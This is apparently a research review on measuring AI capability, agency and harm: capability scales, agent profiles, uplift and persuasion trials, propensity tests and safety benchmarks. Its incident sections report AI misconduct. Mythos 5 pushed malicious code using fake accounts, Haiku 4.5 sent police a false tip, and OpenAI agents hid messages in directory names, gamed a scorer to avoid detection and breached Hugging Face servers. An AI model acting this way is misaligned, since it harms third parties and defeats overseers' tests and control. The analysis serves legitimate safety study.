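| Languages | A variety | A highly diverse set, including some with little data |
| Knowledge | From several collections of text | On the scale of the web |
| Reasoning | Some problem solving, logic and social reasoning | Analysis of complex subjects |
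| Learning | Further training and adjustment | Continuous learning |

The OECD rated the most advanced language models at roughly level 3. It found them very good at using world knowledge but weak at reasoning, learning and handling nuance, so the rating is a compromise between these strengths and weaknesses.

A hypothetical model meets level 4 on the first four dimensions, level 3 on reasoning and level 2 on learning. Its average is 3.5, its median is 4 and its lowest score is 2. An employer who wants a translator might reasonably use the median, while one who needs a system that learns on the job should look at the lowest score. Neither employer could work out the six scores from the overall rating.

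GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both rated level 2 on the social scale. GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. A care home choosing a companion for its residents would learn very little from the shared rating.

On the problem-solving scale, the OECD judged language models closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve, although they can handle problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability. It put some older planning programs at level 2, even though they are better than any human at well-defined tasks such as planning logistics. The levels seem to depend more on how much of a problem the system has to interpret than on how hard the problem is. The Riemann hypothesis is a precisely stated problem, so in some ways a proof of it fits the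 lower levels better than level 4, where a system has to notice problems in a complex social setting.

The ratings quickly became dated. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, seven months before publishing them. It judged that language models struggle with reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics the models have done since. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for 2026.

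The OECD (2026) has started to build on the scales by comparing current AI with the abilities that each occupation requires and combining the results into a single "AI Capability Gap" index. A lower gap means that AI is closer to what the occupation needs. The paper also finds that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. An accountant and a warehouse worker could therefore have the same gap but need to prepare for different technologies.

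### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scheme for regulators. They compared seven definitions of an AI agent and found four recurring properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A definition can help decide whether something is an agent, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted to record what kind of agent it is, so they gave each property levels from 0 to 5. Three of the scales appear below. The "principal" is the person or group directing the agent.

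| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
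| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

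Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and change its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel determine it from how much control the agent has and the type of environment it acts in. A *simulated* environment is a contained space such as a game. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, for example by advising them. In a *physical* environment, it moves things itself.

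| Control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, every step down or to the right in the matrix raises efficacy by one level. An agent with slight control over physical objects therefore has the same efficacy level as one with complete control over a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rule of thumb and accept that particular uses may need other weightings.

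Goal complexity is different from generality, though the two are easy to confuse. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the version of the paper published in *Nature* in August 2026, gives two examples. A system that manages the world's air traffic has extremely complex goals but works in one field, while a simple household assistant does easy tasks in many parts of life.

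Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rated four systems:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles only partly rank the systems. Claude is rated at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on every dimension, and Waymo is rated higher than AlphaGo on all of them. In the other three pairs, neither system ranks above the other, because each is rated higher on at least one dimension. Adding up the levels puts Waymo first with 14 and Claude second with 13, but counting generality twice ties them at 16.

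### What a regulator could do with the profiles

Each dimension matters for a different decision. Autonomy affects how closely people need to watch an agent, and efficacy affects how much safety work it needs before release. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what its principal wants. Generality affects whether one sector's rules can cover it.

AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any human, so its play can fairly be called "powerful". But it acts only within a game, so basic controls on that environment should be enough, and there is little reason to involve regulators from other fields.

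**ChatGPT-3.5** is barely an agent, because it waits for a request and can't act online by itself. A law that applied only to agents might not cover it. Yet it influences what people think and decide in many fields, so rules for medicine or finance alone would miss some of its effects.

**Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools** is rated as general as ChatGPT-3.5 but one level higher on every other dimension. It can control a browser, send commands to other software and carry out long sequences of actions, so checking its final answer is no longer enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools can change the profile even if the model stays the same, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

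**Waymo's car** can injure people, and nobody can undo a crash. It therefore needs continuous monitoring, a way to override it and thorough physical safety checks. But it only drives, so transport rules can deal with most of the risk. Someone who judged AI risk mainly by generality would underestimate the danger from this car.

The *Nature* version concludes that a stronger agent does not always need more governance, 凤凰网 reports. It also questions whether a human supervisor is much of a safeguard for highly autonomous systems. An agent controlling an electricity grid could misread a change in voltage and reroute power several times before its supervisor understood the first alarm. The regulator would have to check that the supervisor has enough time, information and authority to take over. The agent would also need complete logs, built-in stopping conditions and an emergency shutdown.

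These recommendations are sensible, but they are based on reasoning about how agents could fail rather than on data about how often agents at each level cause harm. Until someone collects that data, the levels are best used as a checklist of questions.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. It demonstrates this by giving one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, the same research report to write in five ways. Only the user's role changes:

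1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising an article.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any task.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or wants permission for an important step.
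5. As an *observer*, the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

Conversely, a weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough, like a program that does calculations in the background all day.

This affects how companies should set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Some thresholds depend on whether a model can complete a task, such as earning money, by itself. An agent that succeeds alone would then count as more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval. But if the user only has to click "yes", the two pose similar risks.

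The essay proposes *autonomy certificates*, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, with evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. This should suit products that change occasionally but could burden those that gain new tools every week.

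The essay suggests finding an agent's level by first having it attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it doesn't reach the required success rate, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement until it does. The agent gets level 5 if it needs no help, level 4 if it needs only approvals, and so on.

This seems to make the autonomy rating depend on capability again. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would get a low rating, because it needs a lot of help to succeed. A developer could also raise the rating by giving the agent easier tasks. For a certificate that limits what an agent may do without permission, it would make more sense to record how often the agent stops to ask.

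### Would other experts give the same ratings?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the ratings themselves and don't report having other experts rate the same systems. Some of their choices are debatable. They give AlphaGo level 3 for autonomy, partly because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But it chooses every move itself, which arguably fits level 4, "all tasks *in certain circumstances*". They also give it an efficacy of 1 because it can't change the rules of Go, although they describe it as having complete mastery of a simulated environment, which would earn a 3 in their matrix. If both ratings were changed, AlphaGo would match Waymo on autonomy and Claude on efficacy.

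The three environments also don't cover software that acts directly on other software. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked real servers, so their environment wasn't simulated. They didn't need a person to carry out their actions, so it wasn't mediated, and they didn't handle any objects, so it wasn't physical in the paper's sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude's environment as mainly mediated, but note that Claude can affect the world more directly through other programs. Experts could easily disagree about how to rate such agents, which is a serious problem now that so many exist.

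Better measurement would help, but the boundaries between levels would still be arbitrary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring control by *empowerment*, a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. Agents at 0.34 and 0.66 would be in the same category, but an agent at 0.32 would be in a different one. The wide levels for generality have the same weakness, since level 4 covers both an agent that can work in 51% of cognitive domains and one that can work in 99%.

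An easy improvement would be to have several experts rate each system separately and publish the spread of their ratings. If half of them gave an agent a 3 and half gave it a 4, a regulator would know not to base a legal duty on the difference between the two scores.

Experts also disagree about what to rate. *Defining AI Agents* uses five dimensions, including learning and consistency over time, but not generality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. It proposes limiting agency in particular fields and basing insurance prices on an agent's level of agency. All three schemes include some form of autonomy, so autonomy is probably the safest dimension to build rules on.

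The ratings may go out of date faster than the schemes. The *Nature* version of August 2026 still profiled ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Those profiles are of little use to someone buying an agent today, but the buyer could use the same descriptions to rate a new agent in an afternoon.

### Whether more dimensions lead to better decisions

Four scales with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, far more than any law could treat separately. A dimension is worth adding if it would change what somebody does. The four dimensions meet that standard fairly well in theory, because each affects a different safeguard. The paper alone doesn't show whether officials would choose better safeguards with a profile than with a single risk grade. Researchers could test this by asking two groups of officials to choose safeguards for the same systems, giving one group profiles and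 the other grades, and comparing their choices with what later went wrong.

The profiles also leave out factors that matter at least as much. They don't include capability, so AlphaGo would keep the same profile if it played like a beginner. They don't include propensity either, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra might well get identical profiles if they had the same tools and permissions, although only Sol attacked the surrounding security infrastructure in OpenAI's hacking exercises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix also omits the number of users, even though they write that efficacy rises sharply when a service with hundreds of millions of users adopts an agent.

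## Experiments on harm: capability tests, human trials and behaviour tests

A capable AI system causes harm only if somebody misuses it, it makes a mistake, or it does something dangerous by itself. For a deliberate act such as an attack, someone or something must attempt it, the safeguards must fail, and the attempt must succeed and do serious damage. Most experiments on harm measure one of these steps.

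### Expected harm as a product

A simple formula for the expected harm from one kind of act is

$$H = N \times f \times p \times L$$

- $N$ is the number of attempts in some period. A person may make them with the system's help, or the system may make them by itself.
- $f$ is the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop.
- $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds once it is past the safeguards. It depends heavily on the system's capability.
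- $L$ is the average severity of a success, for example in lives or money.

In an invented example, people use a weak system for 1,000 attempts to cause harm a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a strong system for 10 attempts, each with a 5% chance. If neither system has safeguards, the expected number of successes is 1 for the weak system and 0.5 for the strong one. An attempt with the strong system is 50 times as likely to succeed, but the weak system causes twice as much expected harm if all successes are equally bad. This could happen if anyone can download the weak system but only vetted customers can use the strong one.

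Changing another factor can reverse the order. A filter that stops 90% of attempts with the weak system would cut its expected successes to 0.1. The strong system would also be more harmful if each of its successes did 100 times as much damage.

Some of these people would have succeeded without any AI. If the weak system's users would have had a 0.08% chance of success without it, the system adds only 0.2 successes to the 0.8 expected anyway. If the strong system's users would have had a 1% chance, it adds 0.4. These added successes are called uplift, and by this measure the strong system again does more harm. Calculating uplift requires knowing how often people succeed without the system.

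Nobody knows the values of these four factors well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's capability an imperfect proxy for its risk, but explains that people use it because risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very wide range instead of a clear threshold. If each of the four factors could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction. It therefore makes sense to measure the factors separately, as long as nobody mistakes one of them for the whole product.

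### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests are mainly about $p$. Testers can't let a model help with a real biological attack, so they measure its skill on proxy tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work. Companies set thresholds for some of these results.

Capability tests may be a poor guide to what a person could do with a model. Two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. The best models outperform experts on tests of this kind. But experts wrote the questions, often in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A beginner would also have to keep cells alive by hand, which no written test measures. Tests are probably a better guide for hacking, because both the test and the crime take place on computers.

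### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

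The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

The other measures looked somewhat better for AI:

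- On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

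Together, these results suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners modestly, and they are poor evidence that the models didn't help at all. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

The participants' behaviour may explain part of the gap between this result and the benchmarks. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often produced wrong genetic sequences when people asked for help assembling DNA.

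Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and gave people separate tasks, so they did not test whether anyone could obtain materials or complete a whole project. They also did not test experts, or beginners with long practice at using AI. The main limitation is that the trial can't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, because later models may make fewer mistakes and people may have learned to get more out of them. A regulator could still use the trial as a baseline and repeat it with newer models, but with far more participants or easier tasks.

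### Persuasion in studies and in everyday use

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can ethically let a chatbot try to change people's minds about ordinary policies. They have measured how well AI persuades during a conversation and how often such conversations happen.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

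The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can give. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is worrying because a liar can produce false claims just as fast.

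Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the fundraisers' increase of 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

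Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive. However, participants in such studies have agreed to discuss the chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to discuss the topic.

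Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for everyday purposes for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

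| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 21 points can't be compared directly with the figures from the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured the average movement on a 100-point scale. Velez and colleagues instead counted how many more people would support the payment.

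Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also weak when they did appear, because a passing remark in a conversation about household bills is much less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

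The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of many covert arguments had had weeks to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although this group was not randomly chosen.

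Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than others to suspect it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If a company made its chatbot push harder, more users would notice. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could also detect the persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies.

On the other hand, their chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and they did not train a model specifically to persuade. A less persuasive method can also change more minds if it reaches enough people. Suppose a company covertly argues with 100 million users, while a campaign persuades one million people to have an open conversation. If the averages held, the company would change one million people's positions and the campaign 210,000. The company's figure is very uncertain. It could be as high as 3.7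 million, but the confidence interval for covert persuasion also includes zero.

In the LessWrong post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to real life. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because covert campaigns try to avoid leaving evidence. Still, it is reasonable to treat the results of paid conversations as an upper estimate of how persuasive the same chatbot would be in ordinary use.

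Safeguards can also make a large difference to persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Several leading models could substantially move belief in both directions. But instructing a model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. GPT-5.2's refusals lower $f$, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, but they leave $p$ unchanged and are not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

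### Measuring propensity apart from capability

When a system makes harmful attempts by itself, the number of attempts depends on its propensity to make them as well as on how many people use it. In OpenAI's hacking exercises the more skilled model behaved better, but it is often hard to tell capability and propensity apart in a single result, because a model that doesn't attack may be either unwilling or unable.

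*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that are easy enough for any of the tested models to answer, so a wrong answer probably reflects a bias rather than a lack of skill. One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

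More capability always helps, but a model can have too much or too little caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an "ideal band" of propensity, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = A \, \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big) \, \sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

- $\theta$ is the model's propensity, for example its risk aversion.
- $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band that leads to the right answer.
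- $a$ sets how quickly success falls outside the band. It is larger for narrow bands.
- $A$ rescales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band and roughly 50% likely at each limit.
- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index.

For the three gambles, the band might run from −3 to 1 on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve has no effect and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve. Setting one limit to infinity would also suit a propensity such as blackmail, where less is always better.

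The researchers tested twelve models for risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer beyond their knowledge. They also instructed each model to lean in one direction or the other, with seven degrees of strength. In most cases, the correlation between the instructed and measured propensity was at least 0.9, so the method detects changes in behaviour. It also means a measured propensity describes a particular configuration of a model, because an operator can change it with a few lines of instructions.

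Knowing which propensities a question calls for made a model's success slightly more predictable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, and trained a program to predict which ones each model would get right. They scored the program by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. With Zhou and colleagues' 18 ADeLe ratings, the program averaged 0.68, and adding the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised this to 0.69. On existing benchmarks that the program hadn't trained on, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019.

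These gains are small, but propensities have little chance to affect results on tests with right answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that work for a long time or deal with people. They have not yet shown this, and most of the four propensities they measured are not dangerous. The main exception is answering beyond one's knowledge, which can mislead a user who trusts the model.

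*PropensityBench* (2025) looks at more dangerous tendencies, including in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). Across models, the correlation between general capability and safe behaviour was about 0.10, so capability would account for about 1% of the differences in safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but much less prone to it.

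### Replaying an incident

A propensity test may use a situation that would never occur, so it helps to start from something a model has already done. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

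The institute then replayed the situation in simulations. A replay lets researchers change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

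Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that the model was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attacks in 20% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, it will attack in about 18% of them overall. If a later version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the overall rate will fall to about 6%, although the new version is just as dangerous in real use. A model that suspects a test might also behave worse in the test than outside it. Mythos 5, for example, may have attacked partly because it had decided that nobody real was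 involved.

Researchers would therefore need to measure how evaluation awareness changes behaviour, as well as how common it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, the signs were linked to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Until developers publish such estimates, better behaviour in a test is only moderate evidence of better behaviour elsewhere.

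### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark gives many models the same questions or tasks and scores how safely they respond. The scores are easy to produce and compare, but some mainly measure capability. To check for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

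| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

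Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models behaved worse. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability test was. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these two benchmarks and advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

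Scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge usually seem to rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behaviour often don't. For example, Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt people and then carry it out. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlations, since even the scoring rule can decide the result. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.20 and 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions.

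An improvement can still matter when the score correlates highly with capability. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer. But the score doesn't show whether the developer did anything about safety beyond making the model more capable. The exact figures come from models from 2024 and earlier, and may not hold for current ones.

Later research suggests that safety benchmarks don't all measure the same underlying quality either. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared four benchmarks for agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. InjecAgent measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe.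 The table shows four of the eighteen models. A score of 1 is the safest possible, and the R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first of the eighteen on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. It is a small model, and its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because the score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying it and failing. InjecAgent, on which it did very badly, is more relevant to someone choosing a model to read emails from strangers.

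Wang and colleagues also found that a useless strategy does well on R-Judge's main score, known as F1. This score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In the benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

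Five of the 21 models that produced usable answers scored lower than a program that always answers "unsafe", although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones fixes this problem, because the program then scores only 0.5. But that average had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.16 for the measure in the table. So whether R-Judge seems to measure safety or capability depends partly on which score people report.

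Some safety benchmarks condense their results into a grade. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chatbots prompts in various categories of hazard and measures how often their replies violate its rules. It converts this rate into a grade from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with the rate for reference models. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1% of its replies therefore gets a better grade if the reference rate is 4% than if it is also 1%.

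A violation rate mostly measures whether safeguards fail when someone makes a harmful request. A chatbot that refused every request would have a perfect rate but be useless. A chatbot that explained how to make a weapon but got the chemistry wrong would probably break the rules as often as one that got it right, although only the second would give a criminal much help. The grade also doesn't depend on how many people make harmful requests, so a company could keep the same grade while the expected harm from its chatbot rose a hundredfold because a hundred times as many people were misusing it.

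## Incident reports: where harm from AI systems has come from

Incident reports cover the whole path to harm, including the people who missed the warning signs, while most experiments measure only one step. In five prominent cases, the worst incidents did not involve the most capable systems, which suggests that harm does not depend mainly on capability. The case that took the most skill did far less recorded damage than a theft in which AI was one step among many, and companion chatbots that needed only to hold a conversation led to lawsuits over deaths.

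### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page with a police tip form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

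The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the police called the delay "unacceptable". Both views are reasonable, since nobody acted on the tip, but it went unnoticed for eleven weeks and a more convincing one might have wasted detectives' time.

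Capability had little to do with this incident, because almost any agent with a web browser can fill in a form. The break-in at Hugging Face in the same month required much more skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to ExploitGym, a very hard hacking evaluation that the company ran with reduced safeguards. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in directory names on an internal server.

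Within four hours, the agents had found a way to generate the answers without solving the tasks. They then looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer to avoid detection. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had accidentally exposed online. Agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and take a limited amount of private data. The intrusion didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

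The number of agents mattered as well as their skill. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw. One agent working alone will almost certainly fail. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

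$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%$$

and a message board lets that agent share the flaw with all the others. A test of a single agent would therefore greatly underestimate what the group could do.

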